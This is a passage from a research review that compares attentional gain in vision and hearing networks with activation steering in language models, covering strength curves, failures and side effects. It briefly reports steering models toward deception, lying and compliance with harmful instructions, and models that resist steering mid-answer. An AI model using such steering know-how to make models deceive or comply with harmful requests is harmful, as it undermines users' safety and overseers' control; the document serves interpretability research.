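Training the gains directly avoids the choice between tuning and gradients. In *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Roads and Love (2021) inserted 512 adjustable gains, one per feature map, after the fourth of VGG-16's five convolutional blocks. They trained only these gains, did not let them become negative, and kept all 1,000 of the network's possible answers.

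Each set of gains had one target category. During training, mistakes on the target were weighted by α, and mistakes on each of the other 999 categories by (1 − α)/999. With α = 0.001, every category counts equally. With α = 0.5, the target counts as much as all the others together, and with α = 1, only the target counts. The researchers trained gains with five values of α for each of 200 targets, which gave 1,000 sets. They tested each set on ordinary photographs, on blends of two photographs, and on unaltered photographs that such networks tend to get wrong.

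All three tests showed the same pattern. As α increased, hits and false alarms both rose and the criterion fell steadily. Sensitivity (d′) peaked at α = 0.5 and then declined. Moderate attention therefore made the network better at recognizing the target and more likely to report it. Increasing α past 0.5 made the network even more likely to report the target but worse at recognizing it.

The location of the peak is less informative than its existence. Luo and colleagues predicted a peak at α = 0.5 because training at that value gives equal weight to target and non-target images, and their tests contained equal numbers of each. They tested no values of α between 0.002 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.999, so the true peak could be some way from 0.5.

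Changing α changes the training objective, so training finds a new set of gains. Higher values produced more extreme gains and switched off more feature maps completely. They also changed how the maps ranked by gain, and the rank correlation between the gains at α = 0.002 and at α = 0.5 was only 0.62. So α is not a steering strength, because a dose-response curve for steering keeps the direction fixed and changes only how far the activations move along it.

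Competition at the output does not explain the false alarms here either. The network ends in a softmax, but the researchers took the highest-scoring category as its answer, and dividing all the scores by the same total does not change which is highest. The only side effect they measured was false alarms for the amplified category, so they would have missed it if the gains for cats had made the network confuse trucks with buses.

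Changing just 512 gains gave a higher d′ than retraining the 4,096,000 weights in the final layer, so much of the information the network needed was already in its middle layers. The researchers also tried a well-known photograph of a dalmatian that many people can't make out until someone tells them what it shows. The unmodified network's best guess was a shower curtain, at 5%. With the gains for dalmatians, it gave "dalmatian" a probability of 55%. The same gains that help the network recognize a dalmatian in an ambiguous picture will also produce false alarms when there isn't one.

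### Separating gain from its by-products

Attention also shifts neurons' receptive fields (the regions where they respond) toward the attended place and often shrinks them. Some researchers had proposed that these changes explain why attention improves perception. Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance* by producing each change separately, which nobody can do in a brain.

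The researchers first asked seven people to search for a category in grids of four briefly shown photographs. A cue to the correct quarter of the grid multiplied their d′ by 1.67. The researchers then gave a similar task to CORnet-Z, a four-layer network designed to resemble the primate visual system, and simulated the cue by multiplying the brightness of the pixels around the cued photograph. They scored the network by AUC, the probability that an image with the target gets a higher score than an image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and shifting the criterion does not change the AUC.

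A gain that peaked at 4 raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.80, about the same improvement as in people. It also shifted and resized the receptive fields, more so in deeper layers. To find out which change mattered, the researchers rewired the network to reproduce each one.

| Change to the network | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Gain with all its by-products | 0.80 |
| Shifted receptive fields, no gain | 0.71 |
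| Altered sensitivity within receptive fields, no gain | 0.69 |
| Resized receptive fields, no gain | 0.69 |
| Gain, with receptive-field changes that did not depend on it | 0.78 |

Only the versions with gain improved. The researchers also measured the pattern of changes that gain produced in the final layer's activity. Multiplying the unmodified network's output by this pattern raised its AUC to 0.79, and dividing the amplified network's output by it brought the AUC back to 0.72. Gain was therefore sufficient to produce the benefit and necessary for nearly all of it.

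This is strong evidence about this network and this task. Imitating the by-products of a gain of 11 did not help either. Altering sensitivity within receptive fields gave an AUC of 0.66, and resizing the fields gave 0.68. However, the rewiring matched the by-products only approximately. Fox and colleagues note that larger shifts might help and that the by-products could matter more in a task that involves judging position. A change that doesn't affect the targeted behavior may still affect another one.

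The benefit of amplification also depended on distractors. When the researchers made the detectors read only the part of the final layer that represented the cued photograph, performance rose without any gain, and adding the gain did not improve it further. Amplification had helped the target outweigh the other photographs but had not made the target itself clearer. If steering works the same way, it should improve a behavior mainly when something else in the activations competes with that behavior.

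A peak gain of 4 is far above the increases of 20 to 40% recorded in primates. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the network lacking divisive normalization and the steep response curves that go with it. In a side test, when they raised each unit's activity to the power 3.8 and then normalized the layer, a gain of 1.1 became an effective gain of 1.37 after one layer. The exponent must have supplied the amplification, because 1.1 to the power 3.8 is 1.44, and a larger divisor can only reduce that. RMSNorm has no such exponent, so it should not enlarge a small gain this way.

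### A misleading cue in a network with normalization

In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a vision network that combines gain with division. One pathway extracts features from an image, and a second sends back signals that multiply those features. The network uses layer normalization to approximate divisive normalization. It learned the gains while training on each task, rather than having the researchers set them.

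The trained network showed several effects also seen in people. It needed a contrast of 0.21 to detect a faint striped patch when a cue marked the correct location, and 0.25 when the cue marked the wrong one. A cue also raised a patch's apparent contrast, as in the human experiments. To match a standard patch with a contrast of 0.10, a second patch needed a contrast of 0.09 when the cue was on it and 0.11 when the cue was on the standard.

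The drawback appeared in a task where one of two patches might change orientation. After a neutral cue, the network detected a change of 8.8 degrees half the time. A correct cue lowered this threshold to 8.2 degrees, while a cue to the wrong patch had a larger effect, raising it to 10.1.

This resembles the competitor suppression that normalization predicts, but it is weak evidence that normalization is the cause. During training, the cue had marked the changing patch half the time, far more often than chance, so learning to discount other places would have helped the network do the task. Salehi and colleagues also did not report these thresholds for a version without layer normalization.

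### Following one voice among others

Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) varied the order of gain and normalization in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*. They studied how listeners follow one speaker while others talk. A listener first heard two seconds of the target speaker alone, then a mixture of that speaker and other sounds, and had to report the word the target said in the middle of the mixture. The target said different words in the two recordings, so the listener could identify the target only by voice and location.

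The researchers trained ten networks with different architectures to do this, each choosing from 800 words. The input was a simulation of the signals from both ears. At every stage, the network averaged each feature's activity over the first recording, which gave a value m, and converted m into a gain for that feature:

g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) / (1 + exp(−θ₂(m − θ₃)))

The networks learned the three parameters for each stage along with the rest of their parameters. Features that were strong in the target's voice received a gain near 1, and features absent from it received a gain near θ₁. The networks therefore selected the target by turning other features down. Because layer normalization came next, this had the same effect as turning the target up. For example, reducing everything else to a quarter gives the same normalized result as multiplying the target by four.

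The training rewarded only correct words and used no data on human mistakes. Yet the networks did about as well, on average, as the 195 people who did the same task, and the same conditions made it harder for both. Both did better when the competing speaker spoke Mandarin or was of the opposite sex to the target speaker, and much worse when everyone whispered. Both sometimes reported a word from the wrong speaker, most often when that speaker was loud or of the same sex as the target. People did so slightly more often, perhaps because their attention sometimes lapsed.

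Such confusions may be partly unavoidable, because a gain on a feature also amplifies any other voice that has it. Suppose each of two voices drives ten features equally, and a gain g multiplies all ten of the target's. If the voices share s features, the target's total is 10g and the other voice's total is (10 − s) + s·g. The table gives the ratio of the target's total to the other voice's in this simplified illustration, which is not a result from the networks.

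| Shared features | Gain of 1 | Gain of 4 | Gain of 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | none |
| 5 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

When two voices share most of their features, stronger gains hardly help. Normalization doesn't help either, because it divides both totals by the same number. A steering vector for one behavior would have the same limit if a competing behavior relied on most of the same features.

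The networks also predicted results that nobody had yet looked for in people. When Griffith and colleagues simulated every combination of target and distractor locations, moving the distractor sideways helped far more than moving it up or down, and a target off to one side needed a much wider separation than a target straight ahead. Experiments with 33 and 28 people confirmed both patterns. Because the researchers did not fit the networks to human behavior, this agreement is more convincing than a good fit from a model with an adjustable attention field.

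The researchers then trained four alternatives and compared each with the original networks across 200 experimental conditions. One had no explicit gains and received the first recording as additional input. Another applied the gains just after each normalization instead of just before it. The other two each applied gains at a single stage.

| Alternative | Increase in typical error, in percentage points | Decrease in r² with human results |
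|---|---|---|
| No explicit gains | 7.0 | 0.09 |
| Gains after normalization | 7.8 | 0.08 |
| Gains on the sound input only | 4.0 | 0.04 |
| Gains at the last convolutional stage only | 12.5 | 0.51 |

When the gains were applied after normalization, the network matched human behavior about as poorly as it did with no explicit gains. This supports the order in Reynolds and Heeger's model, which applies the gain before the division. This experiment is one of the few in which researchers changed that order and kept nearly everything else the same.

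This is still limited evidence that division matters. Each normalization in these networks comes before a convolution, so a gain applied just after one normalization passes through the convolution and reaches the next normalization. Moving the gains therefore only delays the division. The alternatives also tended to recognize fewer words than the original networks, which by itself makes them less like people. The researchers trained each alternative in only one architecture, compared with ten for the original design. All ten originals matched people better than the single alternative did, but that doesn't show how much the alternative's score would vary with another architecture or a second round of training.

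The results for single stages seem to contradict those from VGG-16. Lindsay and Miller got their best results at the last convolutional layer, whereas in the hearing networks, gains at the last convolutional stage alone gave the worst match to people and no benefit from separating the voices in space. The two tasks require different features. Units that respond to whole objects are common late in VGG-16, while many units in the early stages of the hearing networks responded to a particular speaker or location. The hearing networks also learned their features and gains together, so later stages could adapt to gains at earlier ones, but Lindsay and Miller applied gains to VGG-16 only after it was trained.

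Selection can also become visible at a different stage from the one where gains are useful. In the original hearing networks, the response to a mixture resembled the response to the target alone only in the later stages, as it does in human auditory cortex. But networks with gains only on the sound input matched human behavior more closely than networks with gains only at the last stage. An experimenter who amplifies a feature at the layer where it stands out most may therefore miss a better place to amplify it.

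### From these networks to language models

The work on VGG-16 and CORnet-Z is closest to steering in one respect, because the researchers amplified features that a trained network had already learned without any gain. But each layer in those networks replaces the output of the one before. In a language model, the residual stream carries an edit past later layers, so early gains may not fade as they did in those networks. Lindsay and Miller point out that connections that skip layers would make a unit's distance from the answer harder to define.

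The hearing networks do use layer normalization, which takes the mean and variance over all channels, all frequencies and the entire recording. Amplifying a feature that is active for a tenth of a second can therefore shrink the normalized response to everything else in the clip. A language model instead computes a separate divisor for each token.

The possible answers were also few and fixed in advance: yes or no, one of 1,000 categories, one of 800 words, or a location. These experiments therefore have no equivalent of the side effects seen when a steered language model gives the intended answer but gets a fact wrong, changes its tone or becomes ungrammatical.

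Finally, the researchers chose or trained each set of gains for one task and mostly scored it on that task. Lindsay and Miller tested the toaster gains with the toaster detector, and did not report whether those gains made the network worse at finding bathtubs. Running all 20 detectors under each of the 20 sets of gains would have produced a cross-effect matrix with 400 entries, in a network where division could not have caused any of the effects.

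## Experiments on language models, strength and the targeted behavior

Image networks recognized a category best under moderate gains, and the strongest gains made them perform worse than no gain. Early demonstrations of steering in language models hinted at something similar. In 2023, Turner and colleagues showed that adding one vector could make a model mention weddings in almost every continuation of an unrelated sentence. A year later, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest recorded activation. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature clearly affected the output in line with its label, but the answer was useless. Templeton and colleagues wanted to confirm that features cause effects that match their labels, and they did not rigorously compare their method with others.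 Later researchers have systematically varied the strength and measured how the behavior responds.

### From weak to strong steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions about strength on 11 language models, with 12 concepts such as joy, evil and lying. They added a difference-of-means vector at every token of the prompt. At each strength, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and a second model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether the concept was present in each answer.

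The share of answers containing the concept mostly followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and the probabilities of individual words mostly rose and fell as predicted. In theory, the words that become most likely at high strength are those whose probability differs most between prompts with and without the concept, but in real models this generally held only when the researchers steered the final layer.

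The S-shape sometimes broke down too. At some strengths the most likely next token was a hyphen or a full stop, the text degenerated, and the concept became rarer again. At extreme strength, steering toward lying favored "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which are words about lying rather than lies. A steering vector may therefore bring up a topic without producing the behavior, and a judge who looks only for the concept could miss the difference.

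Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a different curve. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score how fully each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. The scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. A minority of behaviors, mostly involving formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

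The two judges had different tasks, which could explain much of the disagreement. A string of joyful words might still count as containing joy, but it would probably score poorly for expressing a joyful personality. The strengths also have different units, so the two experiments may cover different parts of the same curve. Bas and Novak found that the peak also depends on the vector's quality. For a vegan persona, a vector built from few examples worked best at a low strength, while one built from more examples kept improving as strength increased.

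They also compared steering with simply asking the same model to adopt each behavior:

| Type of behavior | Mean score when steered | Mean score when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That is plausible, but their strength sweep ranks the groups differently, with persona archetypes and formatting peaking highest and personality traits lower. The ranking of behaviors is therefore less certain than the rise and fall with steering strength.

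Other curves are less regular. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes an agent that could call tools, search the web or ask its user for help, in 50 scenarios per condition. Without steering, the agent made no tool calls in 38% of scenarios. For one trait, steering at a strength of 2 raised this figure to 58%, when it was meant to lower it. At a strength of 3, the agent averaged 4.26 calls per scenario, compared with 1.34 without steering, and 88% of its calls were web searches. A researcher who stopped at 2 would have concluded that the vector did not work. For another trait, higher strengths only suppressed activity.

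By contrast, *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that personality scores changed almost linearly with strength. Its measurements stopped at about the best strength for each trait, so they cover only the rising part of the curve. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steers small models toward emotions and identifies the strength at which the behavior flips, the best strength, and the strength at which the output collapses.

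Nearly all these curves show how often or how strongly a behavior appears, which is closer to a hit rate than to sensitivity (d′). Dong and colleagues tracked both sensitivity and criterion as strength increased. In one of their 16 models, a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, they found no usable strength that kept d′ within the range they allowed, so it is not always possible to move the criterion without changing sensitivity.

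### Multiplying instead of adding

All the experiments above that specify the operation added a vector. Far fewer researchers have tried multiplication in language models. Stoehr and colleagues compared the two directly. One of their tasks used prompts such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:", where the model can follow either the prompt or its own knowledge. For each chosen place in the network, they learned either a vector to add or a single number a that rescales the whole activation vector. A factor β set the strength of either edit, so scaling gives

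h′ = (1 + βa)h

They judged each edit by three criteria. An effective edit makes the model prefer "Berlin" when β is 1 and "Paris" when β is −1. A faithful edit does not change the probabilities of other words. A minimal edit contains few numbers noticeably different from zero.

No edit is best on effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality at once, so the researchers trained many versions with different priorities and kept those with the best tradeoffs. In GPT2-Small, about half of the best tradeoffs between effectiveness and faithfulness came from scaling and half from adding vectors. Scaling produced about 85% of the best tradeoffs between effectiveness and minimality. The added vectors were generally more effective on the training prompts but lost more effectiveness on new ones, probably because they had many more numbers to fit.

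Scaling's advantage in minimality comes partly from how the researchers counted, since scaling starts with only one number at each place. Their faithfulness measure covers the whole distribution of next words, including the two answers, so even an edit that only swapped "Berlin" and "Paris" would incur a penalty. The experiment also doesn't provide a dose-response curve for a single feature.

*H-Neurons* (2025) comes closer to one. A neuron here is a single unit inside a feed-forward network. The researchers collected 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish correct from wrong answers using the neurons' contributions. The classifier needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. They then multiplied the activity of those neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in six models.

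They suspected that such neurons represent a general tendency to comply, so instead of measuring false answers, they tested whether the models accepted false premises, believed misleading text, gave in to a doubtful user or followed harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the gain, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. At those rates, tripling the neurons' activity would add only about five or six points. Compliance did not always rise steadily; in the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, the rate of giving in to the user rose and then fell as the gain increased.

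The same kind of scaling had almost no effect on the behavior used to identify the neurons. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports a test of factors from 0 to 3 on three models, using 200 questions from each subject area. Even switching the neurons off changed the rate of false answers by only 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from chance. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that, in a test with 500 questions and five repetitions, suppressing the neurons changed accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But the selected neurons only represented larger groups of correlated neurons, and different sets of questions produced partly different selections.

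This redundancy could explain why the effects are so small. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal equally and an experimenter triples five of them. The total rises by only 10%. Switching the five off lowers it by 5%, although those five may predict the behavior almost as well as all 100 do. Multiplying a whole direction would avoid this problem, but nobody seems to have published a full dose-response curve for that operation. (*GAIN* (2026) also multiplies activations and cites the neuroscience of gain, but its purpose is to adapt a model to a new subject area.)

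Clamping can weaken a feature that is already strong, but this seems to matter little. Wu and colleagues tested a version that can only raise the feature, and its average steering score was 0.090, compared with 0.088 for ordinary clamping.

### Features that detect and features that steer

Jørgensen and Hansen describe the first half of a sparse autoencoder as detecting features and the second as generating them. The first half has a direction for reading each feature, and the second has a separate direction for writing it. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it, so the label describes the reading direction. Steering adds the writing direction, so its effect may not match the label.

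Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in two Gemma 2 models. They first converted each feature's writing direction into scores for every word in the vocabulary and kept the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list. For the output score, they ran the model on the words "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and took the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens:

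output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

Because the vocabulary is so large, the first factor is close to 1 for any highly ranked token. The output score therefore nearly equals that token's probability.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Moderate amplification had no recognizable effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words about hair. Amplifying it at the right strength made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model only repeated "hair".

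Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, most had high input scores and almost no effect on the output, while in the last third the pattern reversed. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of target words per short continuation rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Choosing late layers alone does not explain the gain, because features in those layers averaged only about 0.8 target words before selection.

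That test is partly circular, since the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 words. A better test is AxBench, where another model scores whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The scores for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| The same features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
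| Only those with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores. Compared with their own rerun, selecting features raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Selection also discards concepts that have no effective feature, so its average covers an easier set of concepts than the averages for other methods. The result still supports choosing features by their effects, as Lindsay and Miller did when they used gradients instead of tuning to set gains in an image network.

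Activity can also mislead in individual neurons. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, measure a neuron's contribution by comparing the vector u that it writes with the full output m of its feed-forward layer:

contribution = (u·m) / |m|²

If m has length 10, a neuron that writes a vector of length 4 contributes 0.4 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −0.4 when they are opposed. The neuron can be equally active in all three cases. Amplifying it would strengthen the layer's output in the first case, change its direction in the second and partly cancel it in the third.

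Steering may fail even with a feature that affects the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected autoencoder features that were more often active in a task than in neutral text, and discarded those that hardly changed the output. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the remaining features in layer 20 failed to respond at any tested strength, compared with 46% in layer 36. This seems to contradict the finding that late features have the largest effect on output. One possible reason is that the residual stream vector grows longer with depth, so a push of fixed size changes its direction less. Arad and colleagues multiplied their pushes by the largest feature activation at that layer, which would at least partly compensate for this growth.

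*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most correlated with a behavior are often not the most effective for steering it. Features whose directions resemble that of a trained detector worked about equally well, which suggests that the autoencoder had split one useful direction into several.

### How often steering fails or reverses

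Steering can strengthen a behavior on average but weaken it on many prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and behavior. They added each vector at a fixed strength to Llama-2-7B-chat and compared the score of the answer that matched the behavior with the score of the other answer. For about a third of the questions, steering lowered the matching answer's score relative to the other's, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. These changes in scores did not necessarily change the model's final answer.

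Rewriting the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven ways of constructing them produced vectors with quite different directions (cosines between 0.07 and 0.86) but similar performance. Agreement among the individual pairs of examples mattered more. The average difference between positive and negative activations represents the pairs well if most of their differences point the same way, but it may represent hardly any of them if the differences are scattered.

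Steering also worked better when the positive and negative examples were further apart along the vector relative to their spread. This measure is the d′ of signal detection theory, applied to activations. Bas and Novak found no relation between steering success and the size of the difference between positive and negative examples (r = −0.05 across 50 behaviors). The two results are compatible if the difference relative to the spread matters more than the raw difference.

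Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that success depended mostly on the set of questions and less on the model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested a different kind of vector, the function vector, on far more models and found large differences between models as well. Other researchers had introduced function vectors to replace the solved examples in a prompt. To make one, an experimenter averages the output of each selected attention head over prompts with ten solved examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and adds up the averages. Adding this sum to the model's activations while it processes a prompt without examples should make it perform the task.

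Da Silva and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks in models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the accuracy the model reached with five examples in its prompt.

| Settings | Half | Three-quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Best layer, strength and number of heads | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |

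The second row is optimistic because it takes the best result from a large search, with strengths from 0.5 to 64. Even so, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of combinations. Many models did better at a strength other than the default of 1, but the best range varied by model. The researchers found no clear explanation in the models' size, architecture or training. Their results concern the ability to perform a task, so they may not apply to attitudes or style.

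Increasing the steering strength does not reliably help when a prompt responds poorly to steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always changed the answer scores, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

Steering sometimes takes effect and then stops working partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, amplified features unrelated to the task. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering continued. Smaller models did so less often. They found 26 autoencoder features associated with these recoveries, and setting those features to zero cut the rate of repeated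 attempts by 25%. This resistance is too rare to explain most failures, but it means an effect measured at the first few words may not last through a long answer.

### When the prompt offers weak evidence

If amplification acts as contrast gain, its relative benefit should be largest when the prompt supports the behavior only weakly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements that suit a persona, such as a narcissist. Before each question, they placed up to 128 example answers in that persona as evidence, and they added a steering vector at different strengths.

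For half of the statements the matching answer was "yes", and for the other half it was "no". A vector that merely made "yes" more likely would not have raised the overall score, which removes one of the simplest criterion shifts. The researchers described the results with one equation for the log odds of a matching answer:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, b is the model's starting tendency, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. The effects of examples and steering add. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, the correlation between the predictions and the model's probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas.

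Steering therefore moves the whole learning curve toward fewer examples. With invented values of −4 for b, 1 for γ and 0.5 for α, the model needs 16 examples before the matching answer becomes more likely than not. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to four. With many examples, the model already answers in the persona almost every time, so steering changes little.

This has the form of contrast gain. If o is the odds without steering and g = exp(a·m), the probability with steering is

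p = g·o / (g·o + 1)

which matches the normalization model's contrast-gain equation with σ = 1. But any decision that turns log odds into a probability would produce this curve, so the result is not evidence that RMSNorm is responsible. The equation also describes averages over many questions. It is compatible with the reversals that Braun and colleagues found on individual questions, provided that those questions are outnumbered. And it holds only over a limited range, because the effect stopped rising steadily at higher strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

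Bigelow and colleagues added vectors, but multiplication should have a different effect. As a simplified illustration, suppose the log odds are −4 plus the evidence in the prompt. The table compares adding 2 to the log odds with multiplying the evidence by 1.5.

| Evidence | Unsteered | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 88% | 98% | 99% |

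Adding has its largest relative effect when there is no evidence, while multiplying has its largest relative effect when the evidence is weak.

No published experiment appears to have varied the evidence in the prompt while scaling a feature by a fixed factor, which would test the prediction for multiplication. Comparing behaviors that are common without steering with those that are rare is not a substitute for this test. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorts traits this way, but it defines a "natural" trait as one that scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. Natural traits respond weakly by definition, and a trait that starts at 95 could gain only 5 points whatever the mechanism.

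## Experiments on language models, changes in behaviors nobody targeted

Most experiments on steering strength measure only the behavior researchers meant to change. Looking for other changes takes more work, because a steered model could change in any way and researchers have to decide in advance what to measure. The earliest systematic attempt covered a few social biases and political opinions in one model. A more recent one measured how steering each of 67 behaviors changes all the others.

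### Bias and political answers in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed up the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with quantitative tests. The researchers chose 29 autoencoder features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet. They added each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and ran every test on every feature. The tests covered general and medical knowledge, nine kinds of social bias, and opinions on abortion and immigration.

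Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the knowledge scores. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range, and the usable range was about the same for all 29 features. Steering within this range still had side effects. Raising the strength of a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for concerns about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

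Some side effects were beneficial. Amplifying a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the same questions.

The researchers picked features by the texts that activate them, which are a poor guide to a feature's effects. They also estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, so small shifts are unreliable. In a preliminary comparison, prompts aimed at the same political opinions had off-target effects comparable to those of steering. Part of the link between abortion and immigration may therefore come from associations the model learned in training, which any method of changing its opinions would bring out.

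### The same goal, different side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, widened the search to 18 datasets in nine areas. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, with goals that included fewer hallucinations and less social bias. They summarized the side effects of each intervention in one number:

entanglement = √(mean of (score after − score before)²)

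The mean covers the datasets outside the targeted area. Squaring the changes keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. If one of four scores rises by 10 points, another falls by 10 and the other two don't change, the entanglement is 7.1 points even though the average change is zero.

Steering most changed social behaviors, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, and moral and political judgments. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models. The largest deterioration in a social behavior was 76%. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so a researcher who checked only reasoning would have concluded that steering had almost no side effects.

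The direction of a side effect could differ between models. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. The direction could also differ between two vectors with the same goal. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods made the model invent fewer facts, but one also reduced contradictions with the supplied text while the other increased them.

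These results probably understate the side effects of careless steering, because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering toward some goals became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Applying the steering only to prompts that resembled the intended ones recovered much of the benefit with fewer side effects, though it worked poorly for bias. Two of the five methods remove a direction instead of adding one, so the averages don't describe amplification alone. Siu and colleagues suggest that overlapping features cause the entanglement, but they did not test this.

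### Concise answers that seem less expert

Telling a model to adopt one style can change other qualities of its answers. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told three models to adopt one of 12 styles, such as friendly or concise. A judge model then compared each answer with one written without the instruction. If an instruction had no effect on a quality, answers written with it should win half of these comparisons. Answers from models told to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness.

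That result comes from prompting, not activation steering. The concise answers were also much shorter, and the judge may have rated longer answers higher for expertise.

The researchers did use steering to try to undo the damage. They told Llama-3-8B to be concise and also added a vector for expertise:

| | Wins on concision | Wins on expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for concision | 81% | 28% |
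| The same prompt plus the expertise vector | 37% | 66% |
| Prompt for both | 48% | 71% |

The vector restored expertise but removed most of the concision, and asking for both in the prompt did slightly better on each. But strengthening one style doesn't always weaken another. When the prompt asked for curiosity, empathy fell, and adding an empathy vector raised the win rate for empathy from 44% to 82% and for curiosity from 82% to 94%.

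In a later version of the study, Cho and colleagues used eight models and asked for answers of a set length. Side effects remained, and some were asymmetric. In task-oriented conversations, asking for expertise made answers seem more curious, but asking for curiosity made them seem less expert.

### A table of 67 behaviors

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how common such effects are under steering itself. They steered 67 behaviors, from using analogies to checking code for security problems, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured all the other behaviors each time. The results form a cross-effect matrix, in which each row is a steered behavior and each column is a measured behavior.

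They made a difference-of-means vector for each behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer, at every token. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths, symmetric around zero, at which the text stayed coherent. They then sampled four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range. The prompts came from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behavior such as showing empathy can't change if nothing calls for it. This produced about 128,000 answers per model.

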